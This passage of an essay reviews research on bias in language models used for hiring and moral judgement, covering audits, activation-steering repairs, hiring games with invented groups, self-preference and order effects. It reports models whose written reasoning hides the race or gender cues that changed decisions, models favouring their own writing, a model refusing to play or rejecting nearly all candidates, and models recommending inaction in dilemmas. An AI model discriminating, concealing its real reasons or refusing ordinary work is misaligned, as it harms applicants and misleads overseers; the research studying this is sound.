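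This makes an unintended shift plausible, but companies might still have been content with the result. A chatbot that rejected Black or female applicants would cause a scandal, while a slight preference in their favour would attract less attention. To avoid a scandal, a developer might accept some preference as a safety margin, without ever stating it as a goal. But American law also prohibits discrimination against White applicants and men, who could bring claims against employers that use the models. Most companies would presumably prefer a model that passes every test of equal treatment.

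The results for age and disability are harder to explain as deliberate. American law protects older and disabled workers too, and a company that set out to favour protected groups would have no reason to make its models less likely to choose them. Developers may have concentrated on race and gender because those attract the most public attention, and overlooked the rest. In that case, they were deliberately trying to prevent discrimination but did not intend the resulting pattern. Records of which hiring tests the developers ran, and which results they accepted, would be better evidence of their intentions than the behaviour of the finished models.

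## Is the bias in the model or in the instructions it is given?

An employer usually cannot change how a model was trained, but can change its instructions. If one extra sentence in those instructions can remove or reverse a preference for women, it may seem wrong to call the model biased at all.

A bias can be considered built into the model if it appears under ordinary instructions that do not ask for it, because its direction must then come largely from the model. This test is more useful than requiring the bias to appear under every possible instruction, which hardly any bias would do. A model that treats everyone equally in normal use may still encode race internally, in a way that a different prompt could cause to affect its decisions.

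### Telling a model not to discriminate

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions can prevent bias. They gave models real IT résumés under names that suggested different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. The prompts included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

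When the prompt contained little else, the racial gap in four open models was at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

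The gap in the three commercial models disappeared when they had to reason in writing before answering. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, the researchers had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model because Sonnet rejected almost everyone. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four warnings, and 15 points with particular warnings.

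The prompt changed the size of the bias but not its direction. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, whether the details came from Meta, General Motors or Palantir. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity were responsible, but the gap stayed about the same after they deleted those remarks.

The warnings mention discrimination, which might have pushed the models towards minority candidates. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gaebler and colleagues found a preference for women and minorities in GPT-3.5 with and without such an instruction. The prompts also lacked a detailed job description, so they were only partly realistic.

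The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet also mentioned neither in its explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

### Moving candidates to a neutral point

Because the warnings were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal activity instead. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers. Such a list works like a set of coordinates, so the difference between two lists gives a direction. Their method has four steps:

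1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people of different races, and calculate the average activity for Black people and for White people.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction that separates the groups, and scale it to a length of 1. Call this direction *u*.
3. Find the position of each group's average along *u*, and take the point halfway between them. Call this midpoint *b*.
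4. While the model reads a real application, move its activity to the midpoint:

new activity = activity − (position along *u* − *b*) × *u*

Suppose the average position is 3 for Black people and −1 for White people, so the midpoint is 1. A candidate at 3.4 and another at −0.8 would both move to 1. The rest of the activity stays the same, including most of what represents the candidates' skills and experience. The researchers made this change for both race and gender, in every layer and for every piece of text.

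The gaps fell to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method also worked when the résumé gave no name but listed an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, instead of Georgetown or Emory. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so an employer who rents a commercial model cannot use it.

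The directions came from simple scenarios in which the models had shown little bias, so the models must have represented race and gender there too, with little effect on their answers. The added details seem to have increased the effect of this existing information. This doesn't show whether the resulting preference came from human text or from post-training.

### Race in smaller models

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a similar approach. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications. Gemma favoured White and Asian names over Black and Latino ones. Llama favoured Asian and Latino names over Black and White ones in hiring.

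Telling the models not to discriminate often made their decisions worse. Nguyen and Tan measured how much decisions varied by race among applicants with the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. A simple instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma's score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Several other instructions made Gemma reject everyone, which eliminated the racial gap but made the model useless to an employer. Most of those instructions made Llama accept nearly everyone.

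The researchers then looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions in the model's internal activity that together represent race. Swapping two applicants' values along these directions should change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. In Gemma, the best set had 500 directions and matched the effect of swapping names about 85% of the time. Replacing each applicant's values in this subspace with the average across races cut Gemma's bias score by 57% for admissions and 37% for hiring.

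The table shows the percentage of university applicants that Gemma accepted. The last row comes from a separate test in which the application stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name.

| Application | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a name, before the repair | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| With a name, after the repair | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
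| With race stated, before any repair | 68.0% | 57.0% | 70.8% | 18.8% |

The repair overcorrected, and White applicants went from a 12-point lead over Black applicants to a 5-point deficit. It also generalised poorly. The subspace found in admissions reduced bias in hiring, but when the researchers presented the same kind of application as a bulleted list, the repair made Gemma reject almost everyone. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and changed every layer rather than one, so it is unclear whether their better results come from the models or the method.

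The last row is even more revealing because Gemma reversed its preference on nearly the same task. It preferred White applicants to Black ones when race was implied by names, but preferred Black applicants by 38 points when race was stated. The Olmo 3 results had already suggested that models react differently to names and to stated race. The unusual wording may have exaggerated the effect, since few applications say of a candidate, "They are also White."

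A model's internal activity can also differ by race when its decisions do not. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. Approval rates were equal, but the difference in the model's internal activity grew from layer to layer. By amplifying this difference in the middle layers, the researchers could reverse nearly all of a subset of the decisions.

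Pushing the activity for White names towards that for Black names changed Gemma's decisions much more than the reverse, while Qwen2.5 had the opposite pattern. But the researchers used pushes 5 to 40 times as large as the natural difference between the names. By the definition of bias used here, the unaltered model was unbiased on this task.

### Direct and indirect tests

Psychologists have long known that people who reject prejudice when asked about it may still show it in less direct tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in eight post-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. On one standard test, when a stereotype was the only basis for an answer, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that it lacked enough information.

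The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test by asking models to label each word in a list "black" or "white". In one example, GPT-4 labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black". Across more than 33,000 prompts, the models made stereotypical associations in 19 of 21 categories.

GPT-4 was also tested on decisions. It wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for a job as an executive and the other for a job as a secretary. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. Most results resembled human stereotypes, but the models favoured gay candidates.

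This seems to conflict with audits in which newer models slightly favour Black applicants. But in those audits a model can visibly turn down a Black applicant. Matching two people to two jobs involves no rejection, so it looks less like a test of discrimination, and post-training may have changed models' answers to it less. The models tested here are also older than most of those in the recent audits.

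Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Direct prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" was related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Indirect prompts asked it to match the words itself. The table gives the percentage of answers that linked "black" with something negative:

| Type of prompt | Base model | Post-trained model | Unbiased model |
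|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training appears to have hidden the bias from direct questions while making it stronger in indirect ones, but the 91.4% result reflects associations with the colour black more than with Black people. When the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" meant colours, the post-trained model gave nearly the same result, 93.6%. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure fell to 38.5%, so the model linked the Black names with negative things less often than chance. The same confusion between colour and race may affect the word lists that Bai and colleagues used, though not their tests with names.

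Sun and colleagues interpret the result as a kind of race blindness. They think post-training taught the model to be careful about race, but that the model does not apply this care when it reads "black" as a colour. To test this, they replaced activity in a smaller Llama 3 model with activity from a prompt about race, so that the model represented the words as races. The share of negative associations fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

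This is the opposite of Karvonen and Marks's remedy, which made race harder for the model to distinguish. Both could work if post-training taught models a special response to race. Making race clearer would reduce bias where that response offsets a negative association, while hiding race would reduce bias where the response goes too far and favours Black candidates. This explanation fits the separate-bias view, but the two teams studied different models and tasks, and nobody has tested both remedies on the same model.

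### A model as an actor

According to the role-play view, a model has no bias of its own because it only plays characters. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the fact that a base model continues a text plausibly. If the text introduces a character, such as a helpful assistant or a villain, the model continues with what that character would probably say. Its training text supplies a huge range of characters.

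Shanahan and colleagues compare the characters a model plays to the objects in a game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model can play without choosing an object, by giving answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a model does not commit to one character either, and that "it is role-play all the way down".

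On the role-play view, bias in hiring would belong to the recruiter the prompt describes. It might also explain why company details matter, since a model told it works for Meta may imitate the recruiters it associates with Meta. However, the bias had the same direction for General Motors and Palantir, which have quite different public images.

Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about base models, while employers use assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A preference for women would then be a trait of the Assistant. It could come both from the human text the character is drawn from and from the developers whose training selected that character. Anthropic's *persona selection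 model*, a short presentation of the same idea, leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals that don't belong to any character.

A model can keep some of its Assistant persona when a prompt assigns it another role. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was asked, while playing an engineer, whether it was a language model. It said it was both a language model and an engineer. After the researchers pushed its internal activity away from the Assistant persona, it denied being a language model.

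*ANIMASK* (2026) measured how much a role changes a model's choices. Six models played characters in 40 stories, and the researchers replayed each decision without the character description. In about three-quarters of the choices, the model's usual action was acceptable for the character. In about one-sixth, the character would have gone further, but the model kept to its more cautious default. A role can therefore seem to control a model when the model would have acted the same way without it.

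### Changing the role and the wording

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested how assigned roles affect language models' hiring choices. They gave models 332,044 real job advertisements from India and asked whether to call back Mr. X or Ms. X, who were equally qualified. Without an assigned personality, Llama-3.1-8B chose the woman in 41% of the cases where it made a clear choice. When told to be disagreeable, it chose her in 11%. It chose her in over 95% when told to be very open to new experiences or to play Mary Wollstonecraft, an early advocate of women's rights.

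Some roles also affected which jobs went to women. The open and highly conscientious recruiters divided occupations by gender more sharply than the default did, even after the researchers adjusted the results so that men and women each received half of the callbacks.

The bias did not persist when the role changed in these ways. But the models saw only the advertisement and the candidates' gender, which probably made the role unusually influential. The disagreeable recruiter also often refused to choose, citing concerns about discrimination, so the 11% leaves out many cases. More ordinary changes of role may matter less. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, men kept their advantage whether a model acted as a recruiter or as a senior expert.

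The model mattered about as much as the role. With the same instructions and no assigned personality, Ministral chose the woman in 1.4% of cases and Gemma in 87.3%. If the instructions alone determined the bias, the two models should have chosen alike. The role-play view could still explain the difference if each developer trained a different default character. In that case, whether the preference belongs to the model or to its default character is largely a matter of terminology, because an employer gets the same decisions either way.

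The wording of the task can also reverse a preference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job advertisement. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to choose the woman when an advertisement mentioned empathy and the man when it mentioned aggression or supervision. The model favoured men overall when they made it choose between a man and a woman, but slightly favoured women when Gao and colleagues had it judge candidates one at a time.

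Similar reversals occur outside hiring. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports that eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the models saw how well each had performed and had to bet on one, they tended to choose the algorithm, even when it had done worse. Other biases are harder to change. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that telling models to be "neutral and unbiased" left their preference for themselves unchanged in five of six experiments.

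### Predicting a recruiter's choice

A model may be able to predict how recruiters choose without choosing that way itself. If so, its answers should change when researchers ask it to imitate a recruiter instead of making its own decision. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025) comes closest to testing this.

In one experiment, 277 paid recruiters in Ecuador each recommended one of two candidates for each of ten vacancies. The candidates had similar education, experience and age, but most pairs differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they were Venezuelan migrants. GPT-4o-mini then chose between the same pairs under several sets of instructions. One set only described the task. Another told the model to impersonate a particular recruiter, using details from the recruiter's background survey, and to follow the recruiter's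 sequence of steps. A third also limited the model to the parts of the website that the recruiter had opened.

The researchers scored everyone by how strongly they tended to agree with the typical choice of an AI model. The table shows the distance from the average recruiter, measured in standard deviations among the recruiters:

| Who chose | Distance from the average recruiter |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, given only the task | 1.77 |
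| GPT-4o-mini, impersonating a recruiter | 1.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini, impersonating a recruiter with the same limited information | 0.80 |
| Random choice | −0.30 |

Having the model impersonate the recruiters closed only about 14% of the gap between the model and the recruiters. Limiting the information given to the model closed another 41%. Much of the gap therefore came from what the recruiters had looked at rather than from their age, education or personality.

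These scores measure agreement with a typical AI model, not bias. The recruiters were closer to random choice than to the model, so part of their distance from it probably reflects their inconsistency. Two recruiters could also have the same score and favour opposite groups. The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini does not imitate a recruiter convincingly, but it does not show whether the model would reproduce a recruiter's preference for men or against migrants.

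Impersonating someone also differs from predicting what that person will do. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) gave models the same choice problems as individual participants and asked them to predict each person's answer. Some prompts told the model to be highly susceptible to particular biases. These prompts can show that a model is able to act out a bias, but not that it would have predicted the bias in people without being told.

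No published study appears to have asked a model whom it would interview and whom a typical recruiter would interview, using the same matched applications. If a model predicted that recruiters would favour White names but chose Black ones itself, it would have learned the human pattern without following it. If it favoured Black names in both answers, it might never have learned how employers behave, or post-training might have changed its predictions as well as its choices. Asking a base model and its post-trained version both questions would help distinguish these explanations.

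## Can a model form biases that it did not learn from people?

Models have learned from a great deal of text about women, Black people and older workers, so any preference between such groups could come from human writing. Psychologists invented the Tufas and Wekis for an experiment, and hardly anyone has written about them, so a model that comes to favour one over the other probably did not get that preference from human writing.

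### A hiring game with invented groups

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player is a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City and fills 40 vacancies, one at a time. One candidate from each of four groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki) applies for each vacancy. The player picks one, learns immediately whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did.

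The 20 occupations fall into four types, based on how competent and warm people expect the workers to be. Doctors and teachers rank high on both, and janitors and cashiers rank low on both. Lawyers and bankers rank high only on competence, and receptionists and childcare aides rank high only on warmth. The applicants are identified only by group, without names or qualifications. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but this is not in the instructions.

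*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) reports the human results, which come from 1,310 American online workers. Some made their own hiring decisions, while others watched the mayor hire at random. Those who made their own decisions gave the groups jobs that differed more, and afterwards saw bigger differences between the groups in trustworthiness and competence. One participant gave most of the high-status, high-trust jobs to Aimas and most of the low-status, low-trust jobs to Rekus, then rated Aimas as warm and competent and Rekus as neither.

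Wu and colleagues compared 200 of these participants with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each model played 30 games with each type of prompt. To measure how far a player sorted the groups into different types of job, they used a stratification index:

index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs

Entropy measures how evenly a group's jobs are spread over the four types. It is 2 if each type makes up a quarter of the group's jobs and 0 if all the jobs are the same type. The index therefore runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (complete sorting). Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0, because 40 vacancies are too few for chance differences to even out.

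| Who hired | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning in writing first | 0.89 |
| Average of the most advanced models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

A group would score about as high as the average advanced model if 90% of its jobs were of one type and the rest were spread evenly. It would match the human score if just over three-quarters were of one type. The models' average is 65% higher than the human score, and almost twice as far above the score expected from random choice.

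### How one success becomes a stereotype

The player faces a choice between exploitation, which means repeating what has worked, and exploration, which means trying something uncertain in order to learn about it. Suppose an employer knows nothing about the four groups and estimates each group's chance of success in a type of job like this:

estimate = (successes + 1) ÷ (hires + 2)

The employer's estimate for every group starts at 1/2. The employer needs a lawyer and picks a Tufa at random, and the Tufa does well. The estimate for Tufas as lawyers rises to 2/3, while the other groups stay at 1/2, so the next lawyer is also a Tufa. Another success raises the estimate to 3/4.

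If the employer always hires from the group with the highest estimate, the Tufas fall behind only if their failures outnumber their successes. With a true success rate of 90%, the chance that this ever happens after a first success is 1 in 81. Meanwhile, a Weki does well as a janitor, and the employer keeps hiring Wekis for that kind of work. The employer never learns that Wekis would have made equally good lawyers, because it would have to hire some as lawyers to find out.

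All the groups succeed equally often, so this employer would not earn more points by trying the others. Its behavior is not a mistake under the rules of the game, but it harms the applicants.

Real employers are less rigid, but a more flexible strategy has a similar result. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) simulated players who chose helpers from four equally helpful groups. The players chose each group as often as it seemed likely to be the best, so they sometimes tried other groups. They still dealt mostly with one group and underestimated the rest. People formed similarly mistaken impressions in two online experiments with 2,404 participants in total.

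### Did the models really start without a preference?

Psychologists have used the names Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki in published work since at least 2022, so a model could have learned an association with them from those papers. Wu and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

The jobs a group got varied from one game to the next by an average of 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, on a scale where 0 means that the group always got the same jobs. A model might make Tufas lawyers in one game and janitors in the next, which suggests that it reacted to early results and not to the groups' names.

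They also collected 400 choices from each of five models with no earlier rounds to learn from. The index was between 0.03 and 0.23. Random choice would score about 0.02 over 400 choices, because chance differences largely even out. They describe the scores as well below the 0.25 for random choice, but that figure is for games of 40 vacancies. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 2.5 72B scored about 0.2 when they answered directly, so they may have started with some associations. Claude's choices were also unusually consistent between games in that condition, so its very high score of 1.79 may not come entirely from experience.

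Gemini 2.5 Flash is a clearer case of a model forming a bias it did not learn from people. It scored under 0.04 at the start, but once it received feedback, it sorted the groups more than people did. Its bias came from a few random results during the game.

Wu and colleagues also tested real groups, renaming the applicants White, Black, Hispanic and Asian and replacing the jobs with ones that people associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini sorted the groups about as strongly as before (scores from 1.21 to 1.52), but each group's jobs varied much less between games (0.14 to 0.30). The models apparently relied on stereotypes they had learned from text. Biases from experience may therefore matter most for labels that carry no strong stereotype, such as a little-known college or an applicant's home town.

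A model can also take a bias from human text without sharing people's actual preferences. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave ChatGPT and Qwen reports of people behaving in ways that clearly did not reflect what those people wanted. The models followed the reported behaviour anyway. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that scientific papers about human biases could become self-fulfilling, because a model may imitate behaviour that a paper describes as an error.

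### Newer and larger models sorted more

In every model family that Wu and colleagues tested, newer and larger models sorted the groups more than older and smaller ones. When both answered directly, Claude 3 Haiku sorted the groups no more than random choice would, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high. Models that gave fairer answers on BBQ, a standard test for stereotypes that uses single questions, tended to sort the groups more in the game. An employer who picked a model for its good score on such a test could get more of this kind of bias.

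Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw sharper conclusions from past results. Tech Brew describes a model that learned that a doctor it hired had failed, as one hire in ten does by chance. The model then avoided hiring doctors from that person's group and gave the group's members jobs as janitors. One of the researchers said of models' tendency to generalise from very little data, "That's literally a lot of what they're optimized for."

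Drawing sharper conclusions did not make the models more accurate. In another version of the game, each group really was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. After playing it, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the best group for a job 26% of the time, when guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Doubling the number of rounds did not help. A careful employer would also struggle to detect such differences in 40 or 80 hires, but would not need to sort the groups so firmly on such weak evidence.

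### Which remedies worked

Making the models reason in writing before each choice usually reduced the sorting only slightly, and making their answers more random had little effect. The sorting also didn't depend much on playing for points, since the models sorted people strongly when they placed refugees in cities or conscripts in army camps.

General appeals to fairness worked only sometimes. Wu and colleagues tried asking the models to be fair, describing the city as one that values diversity, and telling the models that they themselves valued equality. After that last instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play.

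The most effective remedy was to pay for variety. Besides the point for a successful hire, the player received a bonus:

bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + earlier hires from the same group for that type of job)

The first Tufa in a lawyer-type job earned an extra point, the second earned half a point, and the third earned a third of a point. With this bonus, all the models except Gemini spread the jobs more evenly than both random choice and people who received the same bonus.

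The bonus made variety part of the goal, so the models may have collected the extra points without becoming more willing to test their assumptions. It also lowered the number of successful hires when the groups did suit different jobs. An employer using such a bonus would have to know in advance that the groups were equally able, or accept some loss of successful hires.

Changing the success rate tested the mechanism more directly. When only 10% of hires succeeded, a player rarely had an early success to repeat, and GPT-4o spread the jobs almost as evenly as random choice would. But when Wu and colleagues set a separate success rate for each job, based on GPT-4o's own estimates of how many people could do it, the index rose to 0.82, or to 0.60 when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning.

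Models also sorted groups less when they had more information about the applicants. In the refugee version, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, and most models chose almost at random. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. Real résumés contain far more detail, so a model that reads them would probably sort groups less than models did in the basic game. A model that judges each application in a fresh conversation has no earlier results to learn from, so this problem mainly affects systems that keep a record of past hires.

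### People also stereotype from experience

A supporter of the copying view could reply that models in the game behave like people. Human players also repeat early successes and form false beliefs about the groups, so models may have learned that habit from human text even if they didn't learn the particular stereotypes from it.

The mechanism seems to be the same in people and models. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske tested three remedies on 807 people, and each made hiring more even. Two of them, a bonus for variety and a lower success rate, also worked on models. The third made some groups unavailable at random, which forced the players to try others. People's ratings of the groups also moved closer together, though by less than their choices did.

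The strength of the bias differs from people's, and human text does not easily explain why. Claude 3 Haiku sorted the groups less than people do and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted them far more, though both learned from huge amounts of human writing. If models had copied the human habit, their scores should be close to the human score of 0.84, or at least move towards it as the models improve. Instead, the scores passed the human level and kept rising. This fits the separate-bias view better, since the amount of bias seems to depend on how readily a model learns from recent results.

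The human score may also be low for reasons unrelated to fairness. People forget earlier rounds, get bored or try another group out of curiosity, which makes their choices more random. A model has the full record of the game. The participants were also online workers, not recruiters, and a professional with a strong memory for past hires might sort groups more than they did.

### Résumés written by the same model

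Other biases seem to come from how models work rather than from anything that happens during a task. "Bias" here covers more than treating people differently because of the group they belong to. It includes treating equally qualified people differently for an irrelevant reason, such as which program polished their résumé.

Xu, Li and Jiang (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025) started with 2,245 real résumés that people wrote before chatbots were common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had several models write a new one from the rest, keeping it within the usual length of human summaries. They then showed a model two summaries of the same person's career, one written by a human and one by the model itself, and asked it to choose the stronger.

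Most of the models strongly preferred their own summaries. The study estimated the major models' bias at 67% to 82% after adjusting for the quality of the writing. Each figure is the rate at which a model chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the human one, so a model with a bias of 82% would choose its own about 91 times out of 100 and the human one about 9 times.

Models' preference for their own writing is partly a preference for machine writing in general. GPT-4o had one of the strongest preferences for its own summaries over human ones, but it did not consistently prefer them to other models' summaries. DeepSeek-V3 did, choosing its own summaries over Llama 3.3's about 85% of the time and over GPT-4o's about 64% of the time.

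A model might favour its own summaries because they are better written, since models write fluently and job seekers often don't. To account for this, Xu and colleagues adjusted for features such as word length, tone and grammar. They also asked 18 people to judge pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them, then checked whether a model favoured its own summary even over one that people had judged to be better. The panel was small, with only three judges for each combination of writers. Their judgments provide a human standard of quality, but they don't show whether people also prefer their own writing.

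The models' preference has no exact human counterpart, because a recruiter has almost never written the résumé under review. The nearest equivalent is a recruiter who favors applicants with a similar background or style, which Xu and colleagues did not measure. The models are also unlikely to have learned the preference from human writing, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue. Post-training may contribute, since it rewards a model for answering in a certain style, and the model may then rate other text in that style highly.

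In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose résumés were written with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. It could become a bias between social groups if, say, younger applicants used these tools more than older ones, but the study did not examine this.

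Two remedies reduced a model's preference for its own writing over human writing by 17% to 63%. One was an instruction to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its content. The other combined the model's vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing.

### The candidate listed first

When a model chooses between two job applicants, the order in which it reads their applications can matter more than their gender. Rozado made 22 models choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions, showing each pair of CVs twice with the names swapped. Over 30,690 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. The 27-point gap between first and second candidates was about twice the gap between women and men.

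Twenty-one of the 22 models favoured the first candidate. The exception, a version of Gemini that reasons before it answers, favoured the second. Labels and pronouns had smaller effects. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. When he added pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" to one candidate's name, the models chose that candidate 53.0% of the time.

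The models favoured women more in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48, much as employers' preferences differ between male- and female-dominated jobs. But the models favoured women on average in all 70 professions, although the result for carpenters could be due to chance. When they scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, the difference between men's and women's scores was negligible.

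The preference for the first candidate is harder to trace to human attitudes, because no group of people is always listed first. If an employer lists applicants in random order, the preference adds noise but favours nobody consistently. An alphabetical list would favour the same people every time, and could favour some ethnic groups over others if surnames differ between them. Employers can avoid the problem by presenting every pair in both orders, as Rozado did with the names.

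Order affects people too, for example when they choose a candidate on a ballot. Rozado did not give recruiters the same pairs of CVs, so the experiment can't show whether people prefer the first CV less strongly than the models do. Rozado also does not determine the cause of the models' preference, which may partly come from text in which the best option tends to come first, as in rankings and search results, or from the way models process a prompt.

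A preference for the first option may even have influenced the hiring game. The published instructions always list the groups in the same order, starting with the Tufas, while the order of the jobs changes. If a model chose a Tufa for whatever job came up first and then repeated its successes, Tufas would end up in different jobs from game to game. That variation would look like the result of learning from experience alone, even though the model first chose Tufas because they were listed first.

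### Biases that appear only in groups of models

Copies of a model that share information can develop a bias that they do not have when they work separately. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) created teams of ten GPT-4o hiring managers. Each manager hired from ten equally productive groups of candidates over 200 rounds. In some teams the managers saw only the results of their own hires, and in others they saw everyone's results.

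When the managers worked separately, each group of candidates received between 5% and 15% of the team's hires, but when they shared their results, about 80% of the hires went to a single group. The separate managers may well have had favourites, as in the single-player game, but different managers would have favoured different groups, so the team's hires were spread fairly evenly. When the managers shared results, all ten could see an early lucky result, and they all followed it.

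Gao and Bai ran a direct human counterpart, giving a similar game to 2,000 people in teams of ten, with a bonus for successful hires. Sharing results lowered the entropy of the hires by 48.5% among people and by 58.4% among the models. When people shared results, one group received over half of the final-round hires in more than 78% of games. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased* reports the same pattern among professional recruiters in similar experiments.

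Gao and Bai conclude that the models produced the most inequality. The comparison is not quite fair, because the people played only 50 rounds and the models received prepared summaries of the results. The difference is also modest compared with the one in the single-player game. But when one group really was more productive, sharing helped teams find that group sooner and raised people's earnings by 17% and the models' by about 5%.

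Shared biases also appear in groups of models outside hiring. Neuroscience News' *AI's Spontaneously Develop Social Norms Like Humans* describes an experiment in which models had to agree on shared names through repeated interactions. The group developed biases that did not come from the behaviour of any individual model, and a small committed minority could move the whole group to a new convention. *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which three models together made more utilitarian moral judgements than the same kind of model did alone. An audit that tests one model at a time would miss these effects.

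## Do models judge as people do outside hiring?

If the way developers build models gives the models a bias of their own, that bias should also affect judgements outside hiring. Researchers have compared how models and people judge moral dilemmas, a war crimes appeal, speakers of different dialects and the meaning of abstract pictures. Some of this work is about the treatment of social groups. In the rest, "bias" has a broader meaning: any consistent leaning that the facts of a case don't justify, such as a preference for doing nothing.

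### Moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1). As Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, 13 of the dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, set a moral rule against the best overall result. The other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

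People tend to think it is worse to cause harm by acting than to allow equal harm by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, and in the dilemmas about moral rules they usually recommended inaction, whether or not acting would have broken a rule.

The models were also more altruistic than people, but mainly when altruism meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job that you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant taking action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant taking action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

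A model can look more extreme than people because its answers vary less. If 60% of people preferred inaction and a model always gave the most common answer, it would choose inaction every time without having a bias of its own. This may explain some of the difference in the dilemmas about moral rules. It can't explain the 99.25%, because people were split about evenly, with no clear majority to follow.

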